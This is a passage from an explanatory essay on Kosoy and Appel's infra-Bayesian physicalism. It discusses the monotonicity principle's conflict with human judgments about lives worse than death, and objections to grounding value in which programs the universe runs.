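With the largest α, the experienced histories are therefore exactly the beginnings of the agent's actual life, and the minimum selects the whole life. The bridge transform also allows every smaller α, in which the agent's code runs in situations that never arose. Kosoy checks that these extra possibilities do not raise the worst case, even when the agent considers only cases that fit a particular policy.

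Suppose a fair coin decides which room the agent sees, with a loss of 2 for red and 6 for green. Both theories give an expected loss of 4. But if the universe runs the agent in both rooms, the best-off rule gives a loss of 2. The cartesian model has no such case because it allows the agent only one life.

Corollary 4.5 extends the agreement to an agent that also runs other programs on a computer, provided those programs are independent of the agent's own behaviour. The bridge transform then leaves open a wide range of possibilities for what else the universe runs, but they all give the same loss, since a selfish agent's loss depends only on its own decisions. If the agent uses the computer to simulate itself, it should expect to experience the simulation, and the two theories no longer agree.

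They can also disagree when someone else does the simulating. Suppose the agent is really in the green room, and a predictor simulates it in the red room to find out what it would do there. A cartesian agent has a loss of 6, while a selfish physicalist agent has a loss of 2 because it also counts the simulated history. Kosoy and Appel describe this as an artefact that non-selfish agents should be able to avoid. They also suggest that the principle itself might help if the predictor ends its simulations early. A copy whose simulation is cut short gets the loss of its worst continuation, so it would not be the best-off copy and would not affect the agent's loss.

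### Caring about a world

A loss function does not have to be about the agent. Kosoy and Appel first extend the selfish definition to things the agent can't observe, such as the condition of a patient in another room. Under Definition 3.2, a history includes these hidden states, and the history counts only if the universe runs both the agent's decisions and the rule for how the states change.

Definition 3.3 drops the agent's decisions. It concerns a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state step by step according to a fixed rule. In the best-known one, Conway's Game of Life, each cell is on or off, and small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. An agent might want as many gliders as possible.

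A finite piece of the automaton's history counts as real under two conditions. It must include its own past, meaning all the earlier cells that its later cells depend on. In the Game of Life, a cell depends on a 3 × 3 block one step earlier and a 5 × 5 block two steps earlier, so the smallest piece that reaches the second step has 1 + 9 + 25 = 35 entries. And every member of α must agree that the program for the automaton's rule produces exactly the states in the piece, which means that the universe has run the rule on those cells. The loss then has the same form as before:

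L(α) = min over real pieces of [ max over complete histories that contain the piece of L ]

Suppose the agent cares only about how many gliders are in a certain region at the thousandth step. The region has room for 100 gliders, and the loss is 100 minus the number there. If the universe computes a history with 30 gliders in the region at that step, the loss is 70. If it stops computing before the thousandth step, the agent fills in the missing cells in the worst way, with no gliders, and the loss is 100.

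The definition also permits an agent that hates gliders, with a loss equal to their number. This agent prefers complete histories with fewer gliders, as a hater of gliders should. But the worst way to fill the missing cells is with 100 gliders, so a universe that never computes the region has a loss of 100. Computing a history with 30 gliders lowers the loss to 30, so the agent prefers that to leaving the region uncomputed.

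The same construction applies to any agent whose complete histories have different losses. It keeps the ranking of the complete histories and makes the absence of a history as bad as the worst of them. Kosoy and Appel expect it to work for an agent that wants diamonds, with a theory of physics in place of the automaton's rule, but they leave open what to do if the theory involves chance.

If the universe computes two separate histories of the automaton, one with 30 gliders and the other with 80, the glider-hater's loss is still 30. Kosoy and Appel again chose to count only the better history, and another monotone loss could give credit for both. But under any loss that obeys the principle, the destruction of everything the agent cares about is the worst outcome, and adding a world with no causal connection to the first cannot make things worse, whatever happens in it.

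## 2021 to 2023: can human values satisfy the principle?

Most people would reject the claim that adding a world can't make things worse, whatever happens in it. They can imagine a world so full of suffering that it would be better if it didn't exist, and many think the same of some individual lives. Soon after Kosoy and Appel published the theory, a reader asked how it could model humans, who easily imagine outcomes worse than death. Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know.

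A person's values violate the principle only if they count an extra life as a strict loss when nothing else changes. Real choices between life and death almost always change something else. Suppose a patient would rather die than have his daughter spend ten years nursing him. If he lives, the years she would have had without nursing him do not happen, so neither situation contains the other and the principle does not rank them. The same is true for a couple who decide against another child because of the strain on the children they have. The principle rules out only the judgment that a life is so bad for the person living it that its absence would be better.

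### States worse than death

Doctors and health economists have asked people whether some states are worse than death. In *States Worse Than Death Among Hospitalized Patients With Serious Illnesses*, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2016) asked 180 patients aged 60 or over to compare states of disability with death. About two thirds rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death, and similar proportions said the same of depending on a breathing machine and of being unable to get out of bed.

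The principle allows ties, so a monotone loss can express the preferences of a patient who is indifferent between living on a breathing machine and dying. The combined figure for "equal to or worse" therefore overstates the conflict. Some of the patients may also have been thinking of their families.

Health-state valuation separates "equal" from "worse". Researchers describe a state of health and ask members of the public to value it on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. In the time trade-off method, respondents who would rather die at once than spend ten years in a state get a further choice. They can die now, or they can live in that state for 10 − x years and then in full health for x years. The interviewer varies x until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If v is the value of a year in the bad state, then

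(10 − x) · v + x · 1 = 0, so v = −x / (10 − x).

Someone who needs four healthy years to make up for six bad ones values the bad state at about −0.67. Under a monotone loss, no healthy years are needed, because the life with six bad years includes every computation that immediate death does, and more. An agent with that loss never strictly prefers immediate death, even to a life with no healthy years.

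Dolan (1997), in *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States*, used this method with about 3,000 people in the United Kingdom. The study's questionnaire describes 243 health states by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Dolan's model gave about a third of them a value below zero, and the lowest was −0.594. The size of the negative values depends partly on convention, since Dolan rescaled them so that no answer fell below −1 (the six-year trade above becomes −0.4). The rescaling doesn't change their sign, which is negative because respondents chose death.

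The number of states below zero is much less stable. Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing Health-Related Quality of Life*, interviewed 996 people in England with a newer questionnaire and a revised procedure. Only about 5% of the states in their model had negative values, and the lowest was −0.285. A change in method can therefore move a large share of states across zero, so it would be unwise to treat any particular state as worse than death just because a table gives it a negative value.

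People also misjudge states they have never been in. Bruno and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey on Self-Assessed Well-Being in a Cohort of Chronic Locked-In Syndrome Patients*, questioned people who were conscious but almost completely paralysed, a condition many healthy people would consider worse than death. Of the 65 patients whose answers they analysed, 47 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy, and 7% said they wished for euthanasia. The sample came from a patients' association and many members did not reply, so the true share of happy patients may be smaller.

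These results are weaker evidence about considered values than the headline figures suggest, since many of the answers are forecasts by healthy people and might change with experience. But the conflict doesn't depend on how common the judgment is. A theory that cannot represent a preference has a problem if even a few people hold that preference after full reflection and with direct experience. The unhappy minority among the locked-in patients are better evidence of such a preference than the much larger numbers in the valuation studies.

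The surveys also cover only ending a life that has already begun, but the principle applies equally to starting one.

### What population ethics would have to give up

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes that differ in who exists or in how many people exist. Many of its best-known positions count creating a miserable life as bad, and the monotonicity principle rules out all of these. In the table below, "life" means a distinct computation, because the theory counts two identical lives as one.

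| View | Effect of adding a miserable life and changing nothing else | Compatible with the principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Total view: add up everyone's welfare, with misery as a negative amount | worse | no |
| Average view: what matters is welfare per person | worse if the life is below average | no |
| Critical-level view: a life adds value only above some positive level of welfare | worse | no |
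| Negative utilitarianism: only the reduction of suffering matters | worse | no |
| Antinatalism: coming into existence is always a harm | worse | no |
| Total view with a floor: a miserable life counts as zero | no change | yes |
| Best-off view: only the best life matters | no change | yes |
| Complete indifference to which lives exist | no change | yes |

Few people defend the moral views that satisfy the principle. Of these, the total view with a floor comes closest to ordinary morality, but it differs on the judgments people are most confident about.

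In 1967, the philosopher Jan Narveson drew attention to two judgments that philosophers now call the Asymmetry. People have a strong reason not to create a child who would be miserable, but no comparable reason to create a child who would be happy. The principle is compatible with the judgment about the happy child, since an agent may be indifferent to additional happy lives, but it rules out the judgment about the miserable child, the one that hardly anyone disputes.

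In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discusses "mere addition", which means adding people whose lives are worth living, who affect nobody else and whose existence involves no injustice. It is hard to see how this could make an outcome worse. Under the monotonicity principle, it can't, even if the added lives aren't worth living. Parfit's argument goes on to the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. The monotonicity principle doesn't imply this by itself. Neither population's set of computations contains the other's, so an agent may rank them either way.

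An agent that obeys the principle can also care a great deal about how well people live. Like the agent that likes red and gets nothing from green, it can put a high value on replacing a miserable life with a happy one, and none on preventing the miserable life without replacing it. As a doctor, this agent would work hard to improve its patients' lives, but it would give no weight to the judgment that a child should not be born into certain agony.

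### The explanations of 2021

Kosoy and Appel conceded that preferences that violate the principle seem coherent and that humans arguably have them. They listed four ways to understand this, roughly from most to least plausible.

#### Humans are not perfect physicalists

On this account, the principle applies to any perfect physicalist, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Kosoy and Appel question why anyone would expect them to be, since survival in the ancestral environment didn't require physicalism, and people took many centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically privileged. Humans might need a different theory, one of cartesian agents in a physicalist universe. This theory could add to each physical hypothesis a "theory of epiphenomena", which would predict, for example, which of several copies "I" will turn out to be.

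This allows for a wish to die. In the cartesian model every life has the same fixed length, so death has to appear as a stretch of blank observations, and a cartesian loss can assign any value to that stretch. For example, the loss can be 6 for "bad, then blank" and 10 for "bad, bad".

It helps less with concern for other people. Someone who objects to an unconnected world full of misery has no observations of it, not even blank ones, yet the objection feels no less firm than the wish to avoid one's own agony. To account for this objection, a cartesian theory would have to extend the loss to things its agent never observes.

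The claim that perfect physicalists *must* obey the principle has a more basic problem. The principle comes from how the bridge transform treats what the agent hasn't observed, not from the idea that only computations matter. So a thorough physicalist can disagree with Kosoy and Appel about that one operation and still think that some lives would be better not lived. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later took this position in effect. It keeps the metaphysics, replaces the definitions, and describes the monotonicity requirement as the biggest limitation of the earlier version.

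#### The formalism is wrong

Kosoy and Appel considered a simple repair, which keeps only the maximal points of the bridge transform. This breaks the rule that better descriptions may only narrow beliefs. In the dark-screen example, the repaired agent would conclude that the unwanted program is not running and expect a loss of 0. A description that includes the memory chip would raise its worst-case loss to 1.

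A Bayesian would find nothing strange in that, since people often learn that things are worse than they thought. The problem with the repair is that it makes the agent too certain. A Bayesian who gives the program a 1% chance of running unseen can update when the chip is discovered, but an agent that keeps only maximal points has already ruled that possibility out, based only on a coarse description. Because the repair always rules out unseen computation and the 2021 transform never does, neither lets the agent conclude that the program is probably not running, as most people would if they saw a dark screen.

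This makes the answer "the formalism is wrong" more attractive than its second place on the list suggests. The conflict with human values arises at a step where the formalism also represents ordinary human uncertainty badly. The open question in 2021 was whether a better treatment existed that still allowed the agent to learn.

#### No agent can be certain that death is the end

An agent has never died before, so if it keeps an open mind, it must leave some probability that what looks like death is not death. This is enough to make apparent death better than the worst possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel suggest that people who seem to prefer death may really have a prior biased against believing in death.

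The two-step life from Definition 3.1 makes this concrete. After a bad first step, real death has a loss of 10 and so has a second bad step, while a good second step brings the total down to 5. Let p be the probability that apparent death leads to a good second step somewhere else, and q the probability that the second step is good if the agent stays. The expected losses are

- 10 − 5p for apparent death;
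- 10 − 5q for staying alive.

The agent chooses apparent death whenever p is greater than q. For example, if it sees a 2% chance of a pleasant afterlife and a 1% chance of recovery, the loss is 9.90 for apparent death and 9.95 for staying alive, so it chooses apparent death.

An agent that reasons like this is gambling on existing somewhere better, not trying to stop existing. The gamble is one-sided because real death already has the highest loss that a continuation can have. The chance of a pleasant afterlife can therefore make dying more attractive, but the chance of a hellish one can't make it worse than if death were final. Hamlet hesitates because the afterlife might be worse than his present life, or worse than nothing. A monotone agent can have the first fear but not the second.

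This explanation doesn't fit actual people well. It implies that someone who firmly believes death is final has no reason of their own to choose it, however bad their condition. Yet plenty of people with that belief say they would want to die in some circumstances, often because death is final. Non-religious people also tend to support assisted dying more than religious people do, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because religious prohibitions on suicide and fear of punishment could also explain the difference.

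Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning applies to unselfish agents. It might apply to a decision about whether to destroy a world, because the apparent destruction could be incomplete. But it's hard to see how it applies to a decision not to create somebody, since the person who leaves the machine off isn't hoping that the tortured program will have a better life elsewhere.

#### Accept the consequence

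The last possibility is to accept the odd results as correct. An agent would then be right to run a program full of agony for a benefit of 0.01, and to do so again with a different program each time someone offered the trade.

People sometimes revise a moral judgment because a good theory contradicts it, but the theory has to give a reason. The 2021 derivation gives an unusual one, that refusing to create agony cannot improve the agent's worst case. This doesn't show that agony is harmless, and the tortured program is still bad under the original loss function. One can therefore accept the agent's behaviour without accepting that no life is bad, a claim the proof doesn't support.

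The case for accepting the behaviour also depends on the argument's premises, including the requirement that better information only narrow beliefs. Someone who finds the conclusion monstrous can reject that requirement instead. Few people are as sure of it as they are that one shouldn't create a child for torture. Kosoy and Appel put accepting the behaviour at the bottom of their list of options, which seems right.

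They drew no final conclusion from the four, but argued for continuing to study monotonic agents because the work might lead to a natural extension that avoids the principle. If it didn't, it would at least clarify what such an extension has to achieve.

### From boring to weird

Kosoy gave the reader who had asked about humans a longer list of suggestions, ordered roughly from "boring" to "weird". It begins with the suggestion that the framework is wrong, or incomplete in a way that some extension could fix. She said some obvious extensions existed but looked uglier, and that it was hard to tell without more research whether they broke anything important. Next is that humans just aren't physicalist agents, which she offered as the reason they took so long to come up with science. Three further suggestions are new.

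One possibility is that humans are cartesian and that, if they thought for long enough, they would come to believe in a simulator or a deity, who would be a physicalist. Kosoy added that this conclusion would be normatively correct for humans. That is in tension with the case for infra-Bayesian physicalism, because Kosoy and Appel had criticised cartesian agents for being susceptible to persuasion by a simulator with simple bridge rules, and this view treats the same susceptibility as correct reasoning in humans.

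Another appeals to cosmology. The expansion of the universe appears to leave a finite region within anyone's reach, and so a finite number of computations that can ever run. An agent that assigns only positive value to computations will then still object to some of them, because they take up room. This would explain why humans dislike miserable lives without any negative values at all. (Kosoy thought the finiteness unsurprising from a physicalist's point of view. An infinite universe tends to run every possible computation, so nothing an agent does there makes a difference, and a physicalist can mostly ignore the hypothesis.)

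The explanation doesn't match why people object to torture, or how strongly. Suppose the universe has room for 100 units of computation, and each happy life uses one unit and has a value of 1. A life of torture that uses one unit displaces one happy life, while a pointless weather simulation that uses 50 units displaces 50. On this account, the simulation is 50 times as bad as the torture, and neither is bad at all if there is room to spare.

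The weirdest suggestion is that we are confused when we think hell is worse than death, perhaps because people in hell have no qualia, or subjective experience. Kosoy connected this to the view, natural for physicalists, that only the best-off future copy of a person matters to that person. One could imagine that every person always has a "dead copy" too. When something worse than death happened to the apparent person, their experience would pass to the dead copy, so nobody would ever experience anything worse than death.

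This would reconcile the principle with the way people talk, but it dismisses the strongest evidence. Some patients recover from conditions they found unbearable and remember them. If nobody was there to suffer, those memories are false, and so is every report anyone has made while in such a condition. The only reason to treat them as false is the wish to save the principle.

### The wish not to exist as a by-product of evolution

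Another reader, commenting on Kosoy's later review, tried to explain the human side of the conflict instead of revising the theory. The commenter argued that our ancestors sometimes faced situations that could cut their chances of propagating almost to zero. Because they had a strong need to avoid these situations, evolution gave them training signals that easily produce "subagents", parts of the mind devoted solely to avoiding certain kinds of intense suffering. These parts steer people away from many real dangers, but as a side effect they can lead a person to suicide when things are already so bad that dying barely reduces the person's chances of propagating.

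The commenter concluded that the wish not to exist is an unintended result of a hack that mostly works, and that it is probably not stable under unlimited reflection. In the commenter's view, if evolution could build brains with unbounded computing power, it would never make agents that preferred not to exist. The commenter called this argument handwavy and did not claim high confidence in it.

The claim about unbounded evolution looks false as it stands. Natural selection favours the spread of genes, and an individual's survival matters only as a means to that. A worker honeybee dies when she stings an intruder to defend the hive, and more computing power would not obviously improve on that policy. The monotonicity principle can accommodate the bee, because the hive's survival is a further set of computations, but the example shows that evolution gives no general reason to expect agents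 that always want to keep existing.

If the account were otherwise correct, it would show that some wishes to die come from a mechanism that overshoots. That would be a reason to distrust them, especially in people who later recover and are glad to be alive. It would not show that they are all mistaken, since evolution also explains the will to live, and nobody takes that as proof that life is worthless. A preference's origin doesn't determine whether a person would keep it after reflection. The account also doesn't directly cover preferences about strangers, since someone who thinks it wrong to create a miserable person in a distant galaxy isn't trying to escape pain.

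### Transcartesian agents

Kosoy later modified the theory based on the idea that humans are cartesian. She was considering an AI that infers a user's values and acts on them. If the user is a cartesian agent, an AI that gives no one a special place in the universe may misrepresent what the user wants. She calls an agent transcartesian if it gives a special place to someone else, the reference agent, but not to itself.

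A transcartesian hypothesis is a physicalist hypothesis with an added map τ, which takes each physical state x to a history of the reference agent's actions and observations. The history may be finite, so it can end in death. The actions in it must agree with what the reference agent's source code outputs in the computational universe y. The agent can then use a loss that depends on the history alone:

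L(h), where h = τ(x).

This function does not have to be monotonic, because the bridge transform adds hidden computations to α but does not change the physical state, and therefore does not change h. In the two-step example, the loss can be 10 for two bad steps and 6 for a bad step followed by death. The agent will then accept that its user would prefer death to a second bad step, which Definition 3.1 does not allow.

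The map τ is a bridge rule, so the idea brings back some of the problems the theory was meant to remove. The complexity of locating the reference agent counts against a hypothesis, and the AI can come to believe in a simulation that a pure physicalist would find unlikely. Kosoy answers that the reference agent would find the same simulation compelling, so the AI and its user would still agree. But their agreement wouldn't make their beliefs any more accurate.

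The repair also covers only some preferences. Kosoy allowed for mixed losses L(h, y, α), which depend on both the reference agent's history and the computations that run. These losses can depend on h in any way but must still be monotone in α. Users can therefore want their own suffering to end, and can want to avoid seeing or hearing of someone else's. But if they care about a stranger whose life never affects theirs, and that concern enters through α, the monotonicity restriction still applies in full. Kosoy mentioned a further generalisation to reference agents whose rewards depend on hidden states, which might cover some of these cases but would require more bridge rules.

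About a year after publication, Kosoy reviewed the original work and judged it still largely up to date. She had spent most of that time on learning guarantees for infra-Bayesian bandits (repeated choices among options with uncertain payoffs) and had found no new problems with the framework. The framework was still her best guess about naturalized induction and about what all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become. But she called the apparent contradiction between the monotonicity principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

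## 2021 to 2023: objections to making computation the basis of value

Without the monotonicity principle, an agent's loss would still depend only on which programs the universe runs and what they output, and readers have objected to that too. Some doubt that computation captures what people value. Others doubt that there is a fact about which programs a physical object runs, or complain that the answer depends on what the agent knows.

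### A thing and its simulation

In the 2022 interview, Filan asked whether what an agent wants could depend on the physics of its universe. His example was someone who wants chairs if the universe is classical but would switch to sofas on learning that it is quantum-mechanical. Kosoy answered that in some sense this is impossible, because a computationalist sees "no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing".

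Filan then described two worlds. World A runs on quantum mechanics and contains a computer that simulates a classical world. World B runs on classical mechanics and contains a computer that simulates a quantum world. Kosoy accepted that an agent's loss function can't really distinguish A from B.

Let Q be a program that simulates the quantum world and C one that simulates the classical world. The universe runs both Q and C in either case, so α is the same. Without the monotonicity principle, a loss could value sofas instead of chairs whenever Q runs. This agent would want sofas in world A, as Filan's person does, but it would also want them in world B, where the quantum world is only a simulation. (A loss could also favour a quantum world that has a computer in it over one that doesn't, since these are different programs. But it can't favour that world's being the basic one, because a large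 enough computer could simulate all of world A.)

Kosoy granted that one might find this objectionable, but said one could also find it liberating. In her view, we might all be a simulation running on quantum strings, and that would be no reason to like trees and happy people any less. Her argument is persuasive as far as it concerns what things are made of, since physicists have changed their account of matter several times and people still value ordinary objects like chairs.

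People do seem to care about reality in other ways. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give its user any experiences they liked, and he expected most people to refuse it. A physicalist agent can refuse it too. If the agent cares about its friends, it wants the universe to run the computations that make up their lives, and the machine only shows it pictures of them. The theory conflicts with the ordinary judgment that one should refuse only if the machine runs those computations in full, and then it is much harder to say what is missing.

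Attachment to a particular object is harder to accommodate. A widow wants her husband's ring, not a perfect duplicate. A loss function can express this preference by valuing the ring's history, because a program that simulates their world distinguishes the ring he wore from a copy made last week. But a simulation of the whole marriage, including the ring, would count as much as the original.

### Counting exact copies once

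Filan also raised a question from anthropics, the study of what one can infer from one's own existence. The question concerns two possible universes, one containing a single person exactly like you and the other containing ten. Some people think you are equally likely to be in either, and others think you are ten times as likely to be in the second. Kosoy said that for a physicalist agent the number of copies makes no difference and isn't even well defined, because the universe either runs your program on a given input or doesn't.

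Her argument starts with two servers in separate rooms, both running the same AI on the same input. If these count as two copies of the AI, moving the servers into one room shouldn't change that. But if a single computer replaces them and calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, it is unclear whether there are two copies or one. A computer with thicker wires raises the same doubt, since one could think of each thick wire as two thin ones side by side.

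This shows that the boundary between one copy and two is vague, but it doesn't follow that there is no difference. Nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap, yet a truckload is a heap and a single grain isn't. Counting exact copies only once also creates a strange boundary. Suppose two servers run the same happy life, and one server's camera develops a flickering pixel. The histories now differ, so they count as two lives. Under a loss function that sums over lives, that one pixel takes the second server from adding nothing to adding a whole life. An intermediate position is also possible, in which each further copy counts for less.

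Nick Bostrom raised a different problem in *Quantity of Experience* (2006). In a large enough universe, every possible experience occurs somewhere. If duplicates add nothing, no action can change which experiences exist, and preventing someone's pain achieves nothing because the same pain still occurs elsewhere. Kosoy's view that a physicalist can mostly ignore infinite universes keeps the agent's decisions sensible, but it leaves open what would be valuable if the universe were infinite.

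The theory forces an agent to count identical copies of a person once only when its loss applies directly to the person's program, which is a weaker commitment than this exchange suggests. Kosoy has said elsewhere that two exact copies can matter separately if both take part in a single larger computation. In the glider example from the Game of Life, all gliders in the same phase and orientation are identical, but the agent counts each one because its loss applies to the history of the whole grid. Similarly, an agent could assign its loss to a program that simulates a society and count identical people in it separately. It would have to specify what counts as a person in that program, and a sufficiently precise specification would also settle whether a redundant computer contains one person or two.

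### Does a rock run every program?

A loss function that depends on which programs run is useless if every object runs every program, as some philosophers have argued. Hilary Putnam gave a proof in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Suppose an automaton, a simple abstract machine, goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1 over four minutes. In the same four minutes, a rock changes slightly, going through physical states a, b, c and d. If we define "0" as "a or c" and "1" as "b or d", the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. The same method works for any automaton and almost any object. John Searle claimed in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the same structure as the program.

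David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that whether an object runs a program also depends on what the object would have done in other circumstances. If the rock had started in a different state, it might not have continued as the automaton would. Chalmers found this condition too weak by itself, because an object with a clock and a dial can meet it for any automaton without inputs. He therefore required the automaton's state to have several components, each realised by a separate part of the object, with the right dependencies between the parts.

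The bridge transform also relies on a counterfactual. Chalmers keeps the program fixed and varies the object's state, while Kosoy and Appel vary the program's output and check whether the hypothesis still allows the same physical state. To build Putnam's mapping from a rock to an automaton, someone has to work out what the automaton does and then label the rock's states to match. The rock would have gone through states a, b, c and d whatever the automaton did, so the hypothesis allows those states with every output. Under the transform, they therefore don't show that the program is running.

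The transform leaves open the possibility that any given program is running. The 2021 theory therefore doesn't imply that Searle's wall runs WordStar, but can't rule it out.

A hypothesis can also repeat Putnam's trick through its choice of physical states. Suppose it describes a grey rock by only two states, "grey, and the program outputs 0" and "grey, and the program outputs 1". Each state is compatible with only one output, so the program counts as running, although the rock has nothing to do with it. A prior that favours simple hypotheses helps, because the description has to include the program itself. A program that takes a thousand bits to write down lowers the hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The protection is much weaker for short programs. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later application of the theory, proposes measuring how contrived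 the link is between an agent's code and the physics, but doesn't formalize the idea. It also notes that the substitution test's use of every function from Γ to Γ doesn't feel fully principled, since Γ is a list of outputs and most such functions ignore that structure.

The two tests also give different results for records. A sheet of paper with the trillionth digit of π printed on it meets Kosoy and Appel's condition, because the ink would be different if the digit were, but it doesn't meet Chalmers's, because nothing in the paper goes through the steps of the calculation. Under Kosoy and Appel's condition, a complete written record of a person's life would also count as that life. The record would usually add nothing, because exact copies count once and the record depends on the life only because the life took place. But a predictor that used a shortcut to deduce everything the person would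 do, without the life taking place, would count as having run that person's program.

### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

A reader asked Kosoy whether one could build a similar theory with ordinary probability. She said no, because the bridge transform would then imply, more or less, that all programs are always running. The dark-screen example showed this for one program with two equally likely outputs.

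Let the hypothesis consist of a single probability distribution p, together with all smaller contributions, and let θ be a contribution that passes the substitution test. Choose one computational universe y₁ and replace every y by it. The test deletes the weight on triples whose α doesn't contain y₁ and moves the rest to y₁, where the hypothesis allows at most p(y₁). So

(weight of θ on triples with y₁ in α) ≤ p(y₁).

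Now add up these limits for all the elements of Γ. The right-hand sides add up to 1. On the left, each triple appears once for every member of its α, which gives

Σ θ(y, α, x) · |α| ≤ 1,

where |α| is the number of members of α. If θ is a full probability distribution, its weights already add up to 1, and no α is empty, so every α must have exactly one member. This means that every program runs, whatever the physical evidence.

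Kosoy's "more or less" allows for contributions with a total weight below 1, which can include larger sets. But if none of ten two-output programs runs, α has 1,024 members, so this possibility can have a weight of at most 1/1,024. Under total Knightian uncertainty, for every y₁, the hypothesis contains a distribution that makes y₁ certain. Each of the separate limits is then 1 instead of p(y₁), so α can be large.

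Ordinary probabilities about its own actions can also lead an agent to choose the worse action. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it will lift its left hand. Lifting the left hand has a loss of 1 and lifting the right has a loss of 5. To evaluate an action, the agent counts only the cases in which it takes that action, weighted by their probability. This gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the left hand and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the right, so the agent lifts its right hand. An action it was certain not to take would have a loss of 0, an outcome that infra-Bayesians call Nirvana. With Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour, the agent compares 1 with 5 and lifts its left hand.

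So the question of which programs are running has a useful answer only for an agent that doesn't know their outputs. This suggests that "running" may describe the agent's ignorance rather than the universe.

### Does knowing the answer make a program run?

Kosoy and Appel raised this objection to their own theory. An agent that becomes certain of the digit has to count the program as running even if the screen is dark. Proposition 2.7 extends this to every fact about computations that a hypothesis asserts, because each member of α must be compatible with the hypothesis. But the hypothesis seems to be merely what the agent believes, so a theory that was supposed to give no observer a special place would let each observer's knowledge determine what exists.

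The consequences for values are odd. Suppose a program simulates a person's life and outputs whether she dies happy. If an agent proves that she does, it must count the program as running, even though nobody has simulated her.

Kosoy and Appel had a partial answer. An agent that learns a fact is part of the physical universe, and its memory records that fact. The universe therefore contains the information, and a second agent that knows the first to be a rational physicalist must agree. Kosoy and Appel concluded only that there is "possibly" a sense in which the manifest facts are objective.

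The answer works well when the two agents differ only in what they have learned. Suppose Alice has calculated the digit and Bob hasn't. If Bob's description of the world includes Alice's brain, he can see that her memory would be different if the digit were different, so he agrees that the program runs. If his description leaves her out, it is just coarser, and by Proposition 2.10 a finer description can only narrow his belief.

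It doesn't help with facts built into an agent's hypotheses from the start. An agent designed to treat a mathematical claim as certain, even a false one, will count that claim as manifest in every universe it considers, including universes that contain no agents. Bob has no physical record to point to in those universes, so he has no reason to agree.

Kosoy hoped to settle this with a theorem. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities are equal. Kosoy told Filan that cartesian agents don't satisfy the assumption of a shared prior, because each agent's prior is defined from its own point of view. An AI can therefore conclude that it lives in a simulation when its user, with the same evidence, should not. Physicalist agents don't privilege their own points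 of view, and she conjectured that any two of them in the same universe would agree in Aumann's sense.

The conjecture also matters in practice, because Kosoy and Appel wanted an AI and its user to minimise the same loss, and the two can't do that if they disagree about which programs are running. Kosoy also suggested that agents with different senses could use the list of running programs and their outputs as a shared subject matter, which would make it clear what it means for an AI to tell its user the truth.

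Even if the conjecture is true, the manifest facts would still depend on observers. Aumann's theorem assumes a common prior, and an agreement theorem for physicalists would presumably need agents that start out uncertain about the same mathematics. Two agents that both knew the output of every computation would agree that every computation runs. Such agreement would be enough for cooperation between an AI and its user, who are ignorant of much the same things, but it is weaker than the objectivity people usually mean when they say that something exists.

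### What the physical states are for

One reader challenged Kosoy to explain why a hypothesis should mention physical states at all if only programs and their outputs matter. The theory introduces Φ, the set of physical states, applies the bridge transform, and then discards Φ before calculating the loss. The reader couldn't see how this solved ontology identification, the problem of carrying an agent's goals over to a new description of the world, or how it differed from using a prior over Γ alone.

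Kosoy replied that a prior over Γ would not be enough, because both the loss and the agent's way of evaluating policies depend on α as well as y. One could start with a prior over pairs (y, α), without any physics, but she did not do this because the choice of prior matters. She thought the right prior was arguably the result of applying the bridge transform to a prior that favours simple physical hypotheses.

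On reflection, she added that Φ might be removable after all. Her reason was Proposition 2.8, by which applying the bridge transform a second time adds nothing new if the manifest facts themselves are used as the physical states. In the screen example, "shows 0", "shows 1" and "dark" become {0}, {1} and {0, 1}. The agent might therefore use a simplicity prior over pairs (y, α), restricted to beliefs that the transform leaves unchanged, which would remove Φ but keep the transform. Kosoy left this open, because finding the right prior for general intelligence is a large unsolved problem and the solution might need Φ.

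A simplicity prior over pairs would probably bring physics back, without the label Φ. The laws of physics are short, but a list of all the programs that the universe runs is enormous unless something short generates it, and physics may be the shortest way to generate it.

Kosoy said that Φ was never meant to solve ontology identification. The theory's solution is to assert that pairs of outputs and manifest facts *are* the correct ontology, and then to translate other goals into those terms with methods such as the one for gliders. This answers the reader's question but leaves the difficulty of translating those goals. Kosoy and Appel note that a definition of diamond from classical chemistry and one from quantum mechanics may agree in our universe and disagree in others, and that neither is the right one. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists such translation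 problems among the limitations of the whole framework.

Another sceptic, in a discussion of unbounded utilities, was willing to call the theory a plausible guess but not a solution. To the sceptic, taking it seriously seemed to require believing that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state, and consistent answers to philosophical questions weren't enough to establish that. The sceptic wanted an argument that started from ordinary confusions about when a physical process carries out a computation and resolved them step by step. Kosoy said she instead judges a philosophical claim by whether one can build an elegant and coherent theory around it, whether that theory meets reasonable requirements, and whether it fits with other theories that we have good reason to believe. By that standard, the theory has to be able to describe a quantum universe.

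### Quantum mechanics as a test case

In quantum mechanics, the Born rule gives the probability of each possible result of a measurement. Physicists disagree about what happens during the measurement. On the Copenhagen interpretation, the quantum state collapses and only one result occurs. On the many-worlds interpretation, all the results occur, each in its own branch with its own copy of the observer. An IBP agent cares which copies of it are running, so the theory needs an account of which results occur.

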